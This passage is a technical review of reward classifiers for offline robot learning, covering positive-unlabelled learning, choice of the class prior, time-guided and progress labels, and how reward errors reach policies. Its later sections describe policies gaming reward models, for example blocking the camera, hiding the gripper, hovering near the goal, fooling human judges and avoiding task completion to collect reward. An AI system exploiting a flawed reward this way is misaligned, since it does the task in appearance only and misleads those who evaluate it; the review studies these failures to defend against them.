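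Best-bin estimation is still in use. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to findings that radiologists saw but left out of their reports. For the estimate, a frozen, pretrained vision model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and boosted decision trees separate the labelled positives from the rest, so no large network has to be trained. A robotics laboratory could easily copy this design.

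Their estimates may be too high, though. The values for small fluid collections around the left lung, the right lung and both lungs add up to 0.38. When two radiologists reviewed 81 X-rays whose reports didn't mention such fluid, at least one of them saw fluid of any size in only 20%. The figures come from different samples, but one would expect a gap in this direction if negatives reached the top scores.

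### What a wrong η does

The ideal PU score is ηp_P(s)/p_U(s), capped at 1. The table shows the scores in the original three-state world, where the correct η is 0.25. The last two columns compare the total reward for two steps in B with the total for one step in A and one in C.

| η | A | B | C | Two steps in B | One step in A, one in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
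| 0.25 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.01 | 1 |

At 0.10, no state scores as high as 0.5, so a classifier with that cut-off would reject every frame, including those that guarantee success. But if the scores themselves serve as rewards, the best policy stays the same, because all the scores have shrunk by the same factor.

Setting the value too high does more damage. At 0.50, the score for B doubles, but the score for A can't go above 1. At about 0.60, staying in B earns more reward than reaching A, even though B leads to success only 21% of the time.

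With the non-negative loss, a high η can do more harm than the table shows. At η = 0.50, the failure term adds 0.15 for the unlabelled frames in A and subtracts 0.30 for the demonstration frames in A. Raising A's score therefore makes the term more negative, which can cancel the penalty for high scores in B and C. With logistic penalties, all three scores can approach 1 while the loss approaches 0.

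This fits what Xu and Denil saw when they varied η on the simulated lifting task. They trained a policy with each value, then tested the discriminator on held-out demonstrations and known failures. It tended to classify both sets as failures when η was low and as successes when η was high. At 0.5 it classified both correctly, and the policy performed best. That value also worked best for their other method, in which a PU classifier discards unreliable reward predictions.

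The value of η that works best needn't be the true share of successes, because η also controls how strongly the loss resists memorising. A value of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that half of the policy's frames came from successes. For imitation, the search led to 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. If η tracked only the share of successes, stacking should have had a lower value than lifting, because the policy never mastered stacking. Xu and Denil say that the best value depends on both the task and the number of demonstrations. Their search relied on simulated trials with a known reward, which someone with only a robot log can't run.

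Kobayashi and colleagues tested smaller errors in the prior, using X-rays. They removed 20% of the positive mentions from a data set in which half of the images showed fluid around the lungs, then trained report generators with three values of the prior. The F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms, was 0.79 with a prior of 0.4, 0.84 with the correct 0.5 and 0.86 with 0.6. Training without PU correction gave 0.80, so the correction gave no benefit when the prior was one fifth too low. Each result comes from a single training run.

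The paper's advice on this estimate is inconsistent. The appendix recommends erring on the high side, based on this experiment, but the main text calls a low estimate the safe choice when discussing X-rays that several radiologists had reviewed. With the higher prior, the classifier found more of the true cases (81% against 76%) but raised more false alarms (7% against 5%), so whether to err high or low depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm.

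### The value in the 2020 offline study

Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 for every task and did not report trying other values. It is unclear how far 0.5 was from the true value, because their stated success rate of about 25% does not match their counts of demonstrations. At that rate, each manipulation task should have about 125 demonstrations, with a standard deviation of about 11. Even the smallest count, 161 for the box task, is more than three standard deviations too high.

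If the stated sampling rate of one success in 16 is right, the counts imply success rates of 32% to 60%. After removing the demonstrations, α would be about 0.31 for the box task, 0.36 for insertion and sliding, and 0.58 for stacking the banana. The chosen η would then be too high for the first three tasks and slightly too low for the banana. If the 25% success rate is right instead, the researchers must have sampled between one success in 12 and one in 7, and η was more than twice α for every task. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which figure is right.

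Someone with the data might have been able to tell which of the two readings is right by using best-bin estimation, which was published a year later. For insertion, the readings put α at 0.23 and 0.36, a difference of 0.13. The method's error bound is about 0.08 when half of the episodes are held out and three quarters of the demonstrations pass the threshold.

Under their rule, an episode counted as successful only if the robot earned the reward in at least half of its 400 steps. If the robot completed the task at step 250 and held the block in place until the end, the episode therefore counted as a failure, even though 150 of its frames showed the completed task. Such frames violate irreducibility and would push an estimate upwards.

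The choice of η is easier to check on the study's nine control problems. The researchers counted the best fifth of the episodes as positive and used about a tenth of those as demonstrations, which leaves α at 0.18. With η at 0.5, nearly three times as high, the method still beat both forms of behaviour cloning on five problems and roughly matched the better one on three. This suggests that the method can tolerate a poor η, at least when the loss is combined with other safeguards. The study has no run with η at 0.18, so how much the error hurt performance is unknown.

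### Frames and episodes

The α in the loss must match how training samples its examples. If training draws frames at random from all unlabelled frames, longer episodes contribute more of them. Suppose the 240 successes in the invented log stop after 200 frames, when the block is in place, while the 720 failures run to the 400-frame time limit. Successes are 25% of the episodes but supply only 48,000 of the 336,000 frames, or 14%, so an η of 0.25 would be nearly twice the correct value.

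The error can go the other way. If a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, failures are shorter than successes. With 400 frames per success and 100 per failure, the same 25% success rate means that successes supply 57% of the frames.

The simplest remedy is to draw an episode at random and then a frame from it, for both the demonstrations and the unlabelled data. Each episode then has the same weight, and the right value for α is the share of unlabelled episodes that are successes. Another option is to keep drawing frames and estimate α from frames too, but the error bound must still use the number of episodes, not frames. Żołna and colleagues avoided the problem because all their manipulation episodes had 400 steps.

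### When the share changes

In adversarial imitation, the true share of successes among the unlabelled episodes, α, rises as the policy learns, but Xu and Denil's assumed share, η, stays fixed. A frame that appears only in successes should ideally score η/α, capped at 1. If η is 0.5 and 5% of the unlabelled episodes succeed, the assumed share is ten times too high, and B-like states get far too much reward. If all of them succeed, the best frames score only 0.5.

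The share that matters is the proportion of successes among the stored episodes used for training, which lags behind the policy's current success rate. If the success rate climbs steadily from 0 to 80% and the store keeps every episode, only 40% of the stored episodes are successes. Xu and Denil suggest raising η on a schedule or estimating it repeatedly during training. Repeated estimates can create feedback, because each one changes the classifier, which changes the rewards for the policy that produces the data for the next estimate.

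A fixed log has no such drift until someone adds episodes from a newer policy. But α still differs between tasks, often widely, so each task needs its own η.

### When the demonstrations look different

Quirks of the demonstrations, such as a lamp that is on only while a person records, break the assumption of random labelling used so far and push the estimate down. In the log where the lamp is on in all 40 demonstrations and a tenth of the unlabelled episodes, a classifier that sees only each episode's last frame gives its highest scores to frames that show a stacked block with the lamp on. All 40 demonstrations score this high, but only 24 of the 960 unlabelled episodes do, so the estimate is 0.025 instead of 0.25. If the lamp is never on in the unlabelled episodes, none score this high and the estimate is 0. Using 0 in the PU loss removes both demonstration terms, and the classifier learns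 to score everything as a failure.

An estimate near zero is therefore a useful warning when people have seen the policies succeed. A plausible estimate is less reassuring, because failures among the top scores raise it and quirks lower it, and the two errors can cancel.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested directly for biased labelling. For each of three findings, they used a statistical test on the vision model's output to compare X-rays where the finding had been reported with X-rays where only the reviewing radiologists had confirmed it. The two groups differed for an enlarged heart (p = 0.016), and for that finding the PU correction recovered no more of the missed cases than training without it. The test detected no difference for the other two findings, but one of them had only 20 missed cases, too few for much confidence.

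The same check on a robot log requires some known successes from the unlabelled episodes, and watching a random sample to find them also gives a direct estimate of α. If a viewer finds 25 successes in 100 randomly chosen unlabelled episodes, the estimate is 0.25. An equally cautious 90% bound on its error is 0.12, slightly better than the 0.13 from best-bin estimation on the whole invented log. This estimate does not assume irreducibility or random labelling, and it does not need a classifier. Watching 100 episodes as short as those in DeepMind's log takes about half an hour. The viewer will also notice, without a statistical test, if the lamp is on in every demonstration but in only two or three of the 25 successes.

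## From a successful episode to the moment of success

A reward classifier scores frames, but someone who watches 100 episodes and counts 25 successes has labelled only whole episodes. In a stacking demonstration, the robot spends most of its time reaching for the red block and carrying it. Flat labels give every frame a 1, so most of the frames labelled positive don't show success. Correcting for successes hidden in the unlabelled data doesn't fix these errors, because they are in the demonstrations.

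The general problem is called multiple-instance learning. Training examples come in bags, and a positive bag contains at least one positive example, while a negative bag contains none. Bekker and Davis point out that the examples in a positive bag therefore count as unlabelled. If episodes are bags and frames are examples, a robot log of demonstrations and unlabelled episodes has no labelled frames. *Convex Formulation of Multiple Instance Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Bags* (2017) studies this combination of positive and unlabelled bags.

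### When reaching earns as much as stacking

Suppose every success in the invented log lasts 400 frames. The robot reaches for the red block for 200 frames and carries it for 120, and the last 80 frames show the finished stack. With random labelling, unlimited data and η = α = 0.25, the ideal PU score for each frame depends on what the robot did in the failed episodes.

The table compares two logs. In the first, the failures are attempts at stacking, with 70% of their frames spent reaching and 30% carrying. In the second, the failures come mostly from other tasks, so the robot is reaching for the red block in only 2% of their frames and carrying it in 1%.

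| What the frame shows | Score if failures are stacking attempts | Score if failures are mostly other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the red block | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Carrying the red block | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Red block on the blue one | 1 | 1 |

In the second log, a policy that hovers over the red block for 400 frames without ever closing the gripper collects a reward of 357, which is 97% of the 368 that a successful episode collects. In the first log, the same policy would collect about half the reward of a successful episode.

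The scores in the last column are correct as probabilities that a frame comes from a successful episode. They are bad rewards because few other episodes in that log involve the red block, so merely approaching it is strong evidence of eventual success. DeepMind's log, in which much of the data came from other tasks, resembles the second case. Some reward for reaching can help guide a policy towards the goal, but it should be clearly smaller than the reward for finishing. The early-frame constraint doesn't ensure this, because it covers only the first ten frames.

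### Cutting each demonstration in two

Konyushkova and colleagues use the fact that success comes late in an episode. Their time-guided reward (TGR) labels demonstration frames up to a cut-off t₀ as 0 and later ones as 1. All unlabelled frames get 0. The classifier D then minimises

(average of −log(1 − D) over demonstration frames up to t₀) + (average of −log D over later demonstration frames) + (average of −log(1 − D) over unlabelled frames)

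The ideal score, derived in the same way as for the naive classifier, is p_late/(p_late + p_early + p_U), where p_late and p_early measure how often a frame occurs after and before the cut-off. In the second log, a cut-off at frame 320, exactly when the stack is finished, gives the finished stack a score of 0.95 and everything else 0. With a cut-off at frame 200, carrying the block scores 0.88 and the finished stack 0.89, so the score barely separates the two. A cut-off at frame 360 lowers the score of the finished stack to 0.86 but still gives 0 to reaching and carrying. When the right cut-off is uncertain, cutting too late is therefore safer than cutting too early, as long as enough positive frames remain.

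TGR has no PU correction, so every hidden success keeps the label 0. The harm is limited because a quarter of the unlabelled episodes succeed and only a fifth of the frames in each success show a finished stack, which means 5% of the unlabelled frames have the wrong label. Anyone who combines the cut-off with a PU loss should set η to this 5% share of frames, not to the 25% share of episodes.

The cut-off also partly protects against quirks of the demonstrator. If a lamp is on throughout the demonstrations, it appears in both frames labelled 0 and frames labelled 1, so a classifier that detects only the lamp has a high loss. But a classifier that requires both the lamp and a finished stack fits the labels perfectly, and it rejects every success recorded without the lamp on.

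### Two classifiers that relabel each other's data

The refined method, TGR-i, replaces these rough labels with predictions:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into halves A and B, and do the same with the unlabelled episodes.
2. Train one classifier on A and another on B, using the time-guided labels.
3. Score every frame in B with the classifier from A, and every frame in A with the classifier from B.
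4. Train new classifiers on A and B, using these scores as labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.

The new labels are numbers between 0 and 1. A carrying frame that the cut-off wrongly labelled 1 can get a lower value, and a frame showing a finished stack in an unlabelled episode can get a higher one.

The halves must be separate because a network that relabelled its own training frames could simply return the labels it had memorised, mistakes included.

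The idea comes from programs that learn to locate objects in photographs when the labels don't give the object's position. *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016) explains that a detector often chooses the same regions it was just trained on, which locks in its early choices. To prevent this, Cinbis, Verbeek and Schmid train the detector on some images and use it to locate objects in others (*Weakly Supervised Object Localization with Multi-fold Multiple Instance Learning*, 2015). They found this particularly important with high-dimensional features, including those from neural networks. They use ten subsets, so each detector learns from 90% of the images, whereas each of Konyushkova and colleagues' classifiers learns from half of the data.

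With unlimited data, the refinement would change nothing, because both classifiers would learn the same ideal scores and training on those scores would reproduce them. The refinement can therefore remove memorised labels and chance errors, but not mistakes common to both halves, such as those caused by a cut-off that is always too early or a lamp that is on in every demonstration.

### The 2020 experiments

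Konyushkova and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated Kinova Jaco arm with two cameras. The four tasks were putting an object in a box, insertion, sliding, and stacking a banana. Each task had about 8,000 episodes, half of which were available for training the classifier. Each successful episode had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, which produced 181 for the box task, 199 for insertion, 206 for sliding and 371 for the banana. These counts imply that roughly 36% to 74% of the episodes succeeded, depending on the task.

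An episode counted as a success if at least one step earned the reward, a looser rule than the one Żołna and colleagues used. Episodes also ended 20 steps after the robot solved the task, if that came sooner, instead of always running for 400 steps. Scores from the two papers may therefore not be comparable, although both trace their data to the same procedure by Wang and colleagues.

Each score was the average of three training runs with different random seeds. Behaviour cloning on the demonstrations scored between one third and two thirds as high as CRR with the true rewards. CRR with flat labels did well on the box task but worse than cloning on insertion and sliding. The method of Żołna and colleagues, with the best of several kinds of regularisation, clearly beat cloning. TGR-i improved on this method. It was among the best methods on all four tasks and came close to CRR with the true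 rewards on several.

This suggests that the false positives in the demonstrations matter as well as the hidden successes in the unlabelled data, although TGR-i can correct some of both. Konyushkova and colleagues mention combining their refinement with other ways of learning rewards but didn't test this. The refinement hardly changed the best policies but improved weaker ones, so the results depended less on the choice of settings. One would expect this if the refinement mainly removes chance errors.

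The method needed more labels than the number of demonstrations suggests. To choose the cut-off t₀ and other settings, the researchers labelled individual frames in 59 to 101 further episodes per task. A laboratory without such a validation set would have to choose the cut-off another way, such as by watching a few demonstrations.

### Labelling individual frames

The same study trained classifiers on demonstrations in which every frame had a correct label. It used 28 for the box task, 16 for insertion, 19 for sliding and 47 for the banana. With these demonstrations alone, the policies sometimes did worse than behaviour cloning. Adding the unlabelled episodes, with every frame labelled 0, brought the policies close to those trained on true rewards.

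Konyushkova and colleagues then increased the number of labelled demonstrations up to eightfold. The classifiers trained without unlabelled data improved substantially but seldom matched those trained with it, which did about equally well with the original number of demonstrations and with eight times as many. Unlabelled episodes probably helped more than extra demonstrations because demonstrations contain few examples of failure, so a classifier trained only on them has little basis for scoring a dropped banana.

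Their rule of thumb is that frame labels are unnecessary with 200–300 demonstrations but could help with only 20–50. The study directly supports the first half, except that its validation set had frame labels. The second half is less certain, because the study didn't try the time-guided method with 20–50 demonstrations. The rule also doesn't cover numbers in between, such as 100.

The 40 demonstrations in the invented log fall in the lower range, and labelling their frames would take little work. If a stack stays up until the recording ends, a person only has to mark the moment when it is finished. At 18 seconds per episode, watching all 40 takes 12 minutes.

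### Episodes of different lengths

A single cut-off works badly when some demonstrations take much longer than others. Suppose three demonstrations solve the task at steps 150, 250 and 350, and each ends 20 steps later. With t₀ = 150, only 60 of the 360 frames labelled 1 show success. With t₀ = 350, every frame labelled 1 shows success, but they all come from the longest demonstration. Labelling the last 20 frames of each episode would avoid both problems. TGR's success in the study suggests that solving times varied less than this, or that refinement and policy learning worked despite the labelling errors.

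People rarely stop a recording at a fixed interval after success, so counting back from the end introduces its own errors. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate cut-off for each dataset. Someone marks the moment of completion in ten sampled episodes, and the cut-off is the point by which 90% of them are complete. This takes about two minutes per dataset. The cut-offs lie between 70% and 100% of an episode's length. The success loss leaves out ambiguous frames just before completion. Where stopping times vary too much, as in one dataset of 108,118 episodes, the researchers use the episodes only to compare whole videos.

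Many reward models replace the single jump from 0 to 1 with a progress score that rises during the episode. The simplest label is t/T, the share of the episode that has passed. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SARM* that this fails badly for folding T-shirts, because a fully flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. Their annotators therefore mark where each subtask begins and ends, and labels rise evenly within each subtask. If flattening takes half the time on average across all demonstrations, a flattened shirt gets 0.5 in every episode.

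SARM correctly sorted 35 of 36 policy episodes into successes, partial successes and failures. ReWiND, an earlier model that uses frame order as its label, got 27 right. A policy trained on recorded actions weighted by SARM's scores folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 attempts and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. A policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning on the same data folded the flattened shirt once and never folded the crumpled one. The method assumes that every demonstration goes through the same complete sequence of subtasks. The researchers discarded recordings that didn't, as well as those with serious mistakes.

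Marking subtasks for every new task is laborious. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to recognise 21 basic actions that recur across tasks. Its progress target is −(T − t)/T, the negative of the fraction of the episode remaining. If T is the length of that episode, this equals t/T − 1, so the label again depends on how quickly the demonstrator worked. The recognised action helps the model predict the target but doesn't correct it. *SARM2* also still needs people to annotate about 100 policy episodes once, so that the model learns what the policy's own attempts look like.

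### Success that is undone or invisible in one frame

If a stack falls after the cut-off, time-guided labelling still counts the fallen blocks as a success. Definitions differ on whether the episode itself counts as one. Konyushkova and colleagues require only one rewarded step, whereas *Event2Reward* (2026) labels its test episodes by their final outcome. The simulated episodes of Konyushkova and colleagues ended 20 steps after success, which left little time for it to be undone, but real recordings can run much longer.

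*Grana* (2026) gives an example from an assembly task in which a robot loses a screw, then picks up a drill, takes it to the empty hole and puts the drill back. For 19 seconds the robot keeps moving without replacing the screw, and its progress label stays at six ninths. The label starts to rise again only during the recovery, and reaches seven ninths once the screw is in. A label based on time would have kept rising while the hole was empty.

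Demonstrations seldom contain such setbacks, so researchers simulate them when training several models by playing part of a successful video backwards with falling progress labels. Without this training, SARM classified 30 of the 36 policy episodes correctly instead of 35. Its error on human demonstrations did not get worse, so a test on demonstrations alone would have missed the problem. Reversed videos are still a limited substitute for real setbacks, since a robot neatly lifting a block off a stack looks different from one knocking the stack over.

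Sometimes no single frame can show success. For example, a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot put anything inside. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model a memory of earlier frames and trains it partly on reordered demonstrations. It cuts a demonstration into segments, swaps two of them and sets the progress label to 0 from the first misplaced frame onwards. The model can then learn to give a progress score of 0 when the robot closes the drawer before placing the object.

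Policies trained with RoboLongR succeeded in 31.8% of attempts on 18 simulated tasks, compared with 22.6% for ReWiND. The advantage was 14.2 percentage points on tasks with strict prerequisites and 4.2 points on tasks with a more flexible order. Without the reordered examples, success fell to 24.3%, so these examples probably account for much of the gain. The method treats the demonstrated order as the only correct one, so it can penalise other valid orders and recoveries, as Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge. It also uses new trials with a recorded outcome, which someone with only a fixed log doesn't have.

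Another approach starts from the total reward for each episode. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, treat an episode as a bag of steps labelled with that total, and learn how much each step contributed given what came before. The learned reward can depend on history, but the method requires a total for each training episode.

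### Progress scores and unlabelled episodes

Most automatic progress labels assume that later frames in a successful demonstration are closer to completion. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that real progress is uneven, because a robot may spend a long time aligning a part and then finish suddenly. The assumption can still work well on simple tasks. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how far apart in time two video frames are and use it to reward progress. Their policies succeeded almost every time on nine of ten simulated tasks, but each policy had 200,000 new interactions with the simulator to learn from.

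A progress score can also recreate the hovering problem. If a policy receives the score as its reward at every step, it may get more total reward by staying close to the goal than by finishing early, a risk that Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their method. Rewarding the change in score avoids this, because a robot that hovers in place makes no further progress.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) use no demonstrations in *TOPReward*. They show a pretrained video model the recording so far, ask whether the robot has completed the task, and use the probability the model gives to the word "True" as the score. They caution that a score can rise steadily through a successful video without depending on the instruction. When they checked this, giving the model the wrong instruction lowered the average log-probability from −1.68 to −5.04.

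Time-based labels don't suit failed episodes, because they would give the last frame of a failure a progress label of 1. Liang and colleagues therefore use failures mainly in pairs, training the model to prefer a successful video to a failed one. They call many of these failures unlabelled because nobody has scored their progress, but the outcomes are known. To use this method on the invented log, someone would first have to find out which of the 960 unlabelled episodes failed.

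## How scoring errors reach the policy

Reinforcement learning can work with inexact rewards as long as the highest-scoring behaviour also does the task well. A classifier can therefore mislabel many frames without harming the policy, but even a few errors can ruin it if they make behaviour that fails at the task score highest.

### A bound on the loss

Let r(s) be the true reward for a frame and r̂(s) the classifier's score. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, and training multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. Let V(π) be the expected discounted total of true rewards under policy π, and V̂(π) the same total computed from the scores. If no score is off by more than ε, the two totals differ by at most

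ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives this as part of a standard result called the simulation lemma. Now let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the one with the highest total score. Scoring π* with r̂ instead of r lowers its total by at most ε/(1 − γ). The total score of π̂ is at least as high as that of π*. Going back from scores to true rewards for π̂ costs at most another ε/(1 − γ). Therefore

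V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 20, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The loss can be this large if one policy truly earns 0.6 per step, another earns 0.4, and the classifier gives both 0.5, because training may then select the worse policy. But this requires an error of the full ε at every step, in opposite directions for the two policies. Errors that vary randomly from frame to frame mostly cancel over an episode, and errors that affect both policies equally don't change which one scores higher.

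The bound is also uninformative when the classifier is badly wrong. Since ε is the largest error anywhere, scoring one kind of frame 0.95 instead of 0 raises the bound to 190, more than any policy could lose. Using the average error over the log would hide the problem. If such frames make up 0.1% of the log, they add less than 0.001 to the average error, but a policy that learns to stay in them is rewarded 0.95 instead of 0 at every step.

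The same argument gives a more useful inequality if the actual errors stay in place of ε:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)] + [V(π*) − V̂(π*)]

The first bracket is how much the scores overrate the learned policy π̂, and the second is how much they underrate the best policy. Errors on frames that neither policy visits don't affect either bracket. The first is more dangerous because training selects for high scores and so favours policies that the classifier overrates.

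### Errors that preserve the ranking

Suppose the classifier's errors depend only on the true outcome. It recognises a success with probability ρ (its recall) and mistakes a failure for a success with probability φ (its false-positive rate). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models noisy rewards for language models in this way. A behaviour that succeeds with probability p then has an average score of

ρp + φ(1 − p) = φ + (ρ − φ)p

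Behaviours that succeed more often still get higher average scores, provided the classifier's recall exceeds its false-positive rate. With a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a behaviour that always succeeds scores 0.90, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.73, and one that never succeeds scores 0.05. The errors shrink the differences between behaviours to 85% of their true size, so training may need more data to detect them. With a recall of 0.3 and the same false-positive rate, the ranking would still be correct, but the differences would be only a quarter of their true size.

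*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests how random verifier errors affect training a language model to write code. The peak average score on unit tests was 0.89 when the false positive and false negative rates were both 5%, 0.87 when both were 30%, and 0.78 when both were 50%. At 50% the verdicts are random, so the model can't have reached 0.78 by learning from them which programs are correct. Raising both rates from 5% to 30% lowered the score by 0.02, a small part of the 0.11 lead over that baseline, although nearly every setting had only one training run.

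### Errors tied to a behaviour

Now suppose the robot can hold its gripper between the camera and the blocks. The classifier has hardly ever seen such a view and happens to score it 0.95. This behaviour never stacks anything, but it scores higher than both the behaviour that succeeds 80% of the time (0.73) and one that always succeeds (0.90), so the robot could not earn a higher score by getting better at stacking.

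An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss the problem. If the blocks are hidden in 5 of the 720 failures in the invented log, these 5 episodes raise the average false-positive rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Someone who watches 100 random unlabelled episodes has a better than even chance of not seeing any of the 5.

Policies have also exploited the errors of human judges. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

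Experiments with language models support the distinction between the two kinds of error. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), errors that depended on the policy did substantially more harm than policy-independent errors at the same rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that the harm depends mainly on how often the wrongly rewarded behaviour occurs at the start of training and how well that behaviour agrees with the true goal. In one experiment, the verifier at first accepted wrong answers both above and below the correct number. Halving the accepted range and placing it all on one side lowered the initial false-positive rate, but training went worse, apparently because the remaining errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

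Several papers argue that false positives are worse than false negatives, including *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which studies rewards from vision-language models. The formula above contains no such asymmetry: raising φ by 0.1 shrinks the differences between behaviours exactly as much as lowering ρ by 0.1. The asymmetry appears when the classifier consistently misjudges particular behaviours. A policy repeats a wrongly rewarded behaviour, which makes the error more frequent. If the classifier misses one successful behaviour, the policy may find another that is rewarded. But consistent false negatives can also prevent learning. A classifier that requires the demonstrator's desk lamp to be on would give no reward to a policy that works with the lamp off, however well it stacks.

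### When episodes end at success

The constant φ adds the same amount to the reward for every frame. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every episode's total rises equally. But if episodes end when the robot succeeds, a robot that never succeeds collects the constant for longer.

Even a small constant score for unfinished frames can make never finishing the task more rewarding than finishing it. In the simulations of Konyushkova and colleagues, episodes ended 20 steps after success or at step 400. Suppose that frames of the finished task score 1 and all others score c. A robot that finishes at step 200 collects 200c + 20, while one that never finishes collects 400c. Without discounting, and if training counts no reward after an episode ends, never finishing gives the higher total once c exceeds 0.1. Subtracting a constant from every score would create the opposite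 incentive, to end the episode as soon as possible. That is useful if only success can end an episode early, but not if the robot can also end it by knocking a block off the table.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem for GAIL, whose usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. In its example, the demonstrator moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Another policy returns to the first state once before finishing, so it makes the rewarded first move twice. With an ideal discriminator and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour.

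One remedy for reward bias adds an artificial state after the end of every episode, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state too. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can fail when an episode can end in several ways, because successful and unsuccessful endings lead to the same artificial state. With a fixed log, a simpler option is to repeat the last frame of each short episode until all episodes are equally long, if that frame shows a state that would have lasted.

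### Policies that exploit a reward model

Xu and Denil saw policies find a reward model's errors without anyone planting them. They trained the model by ordinary regression on recordings annotated with the true reward, 50 episodes each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The recordings came from a policy at different stages of its training, from random movement to mastery. A new policy then learned from the model's predictions, with errors of a different kind in each task:

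- In the walker task, it held a walking pose without moving.
- In lifting, it dropped the banana but kept a high predicted reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view.
- In stacking, it blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

One existing defence is to train several reward models and use their lowest prediction. On the walker task this helped at first, but the policy soon deteriorated. Xu and Denil explain that none of the models was reliable on the frames the policy had reached.

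The researchers' own solution adds a second classifier, D, which marks where the reward model can be trusted. The policy receives the predicted reward if D(s) is above 0.5 and a reward of 0 otherwise. The positive examples for D are the annotated frames, where the researchers can check the reward model's error directly. The unlabelled examples are the policy's own frames, only some of which resemble the annotated ones. The predicted rewards must not be negative, because otherwise the policy would receive more reward for unfamiliar frames than for some familiar ones.

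Over five runs per method, results depended on how D was trained. All versions with a second classifier did well on the walker task. In lifting, only the non-negative PU version matched a policy trained on the true reward. A naive version, which treated all the policy's frames as unreliable, improved at first and then declined as it overfitted to the annotated frames. In stacking, the naive and PU versions progressed similarly at first, but the naive version declined again while the PU version reached optimal performance. In the recordings of failed policies, the PU version stopped giving reward when the walker stopped moving and when the gripper left the camera's view.

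The errors in predicted reward support this account. On the lifting task, the plain reward model predicted far too much reward and the naive combination far too little. The PU version, with η set to 0.5, had the smallest error. Because this experiment used frames annotated with the true reward, it is evidence for using PU learning to check familiarity, but it doesn't show that PU learning can learn a reward from unannotated demonstrations.

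The ideal PU score is ηp_P(s)/p_U(s), so with η = 0.5 it exceeds 0.5 only for frames more common in the annotated recordings than in the policy's own episodes. Once the policy has mastered the task, successful frames make up a larger share of its episodes than of the recordings, which include its early failures. The ideal classifier would then stop rewarding success. The trained network evidently did not do this, perhaps because it generalised from the annotated successes to similar frames.

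### The 2020 offline study

The main test of PU rewards on a fixed log is the study by Żołna and colleagues. On the four arm tasks, the classifier and the policy received 64 × 64 pixel camera images. Each episode had 400 steps, and the true reward was 1 at every step where the task was solved. A return of 300 could therefore come from a robot that always finishes after 100 steps, or from one that finishes sooner but sometimes fails.

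The experiment compared seven ways of training a policy. Two used behaviour cloning, one on the whole log and one on only the demonstrations. The other five used CRR with different rewards: flat labels, a naive classifier with image augmentation and split data ("regularised" in the table), the same classifier with the PU loss, the same classifier with the early-frame constraint, and the true rewards. Each figure is an average over three runs, measured during the last 500,000 of a million training steps.

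| Task | Cloning, whole log | Cloning, demonstrations | Flat labels | Regularised | PU loss | Early-frame constraint | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 158 | 180 | 302 | 303 | 305 | 295 | 325 |
| Insertion | 146 | 139 | 100 | 241 | 260 | 266 | 302 |
| Slide | 103 | 181 | 58 | 173 | 214 | 224 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 210 | 129 | 208 | 232 | 257 | 178 | 300 |

The PU version beat behaviour cloning on all four tasks, by between 18% and 78% over the better of the two cloned policies. Contrary to the paper's claim that the PU version outperformed the other methods on all four tasks, the early-frame constraint had slightly higher returns on sliding and insertion. Its lead on insertion was 6, and each method varied by about 3 between runs. The PU version was more consistent across the four tasks.

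Most of the improvement over flat labels came from augmentation and splitting. The average return over the four tasks was 167 with flat labels, 237 with the regularised classifier and 259 with the PU version. On the box task, the PU loss made no measurable difference, and even flat labels came within 23 of the return achieved with the true rewards. On the other three tasks, the PU loss added between 19 and 41, more than the variation between runs.

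The PU version reached 94% of the return achieved with true rewards on the box task, 86% on insertion and the banana task, and 69% on sliding. The claim that it "closely approaches" the true rewards is therefore more accurate for the first three tasks than for sliding. The study doesn't compare the classifier's scores with the true rewards on sliding, so the reason for the lower return there is unclear.

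In a further experiment, the researchers kept the same 189 insertion demonstrations and varied the number of unlabelled episodes. As they added episodes, the PU version's returns rose, eventually reaching the demonstrators' level. Returns from cloning the whole log improved less consistently and sometimes fell. The extra episodes were used to train both the classifier and the policy, so it is impossible to tell which use raised the PU version's returns.

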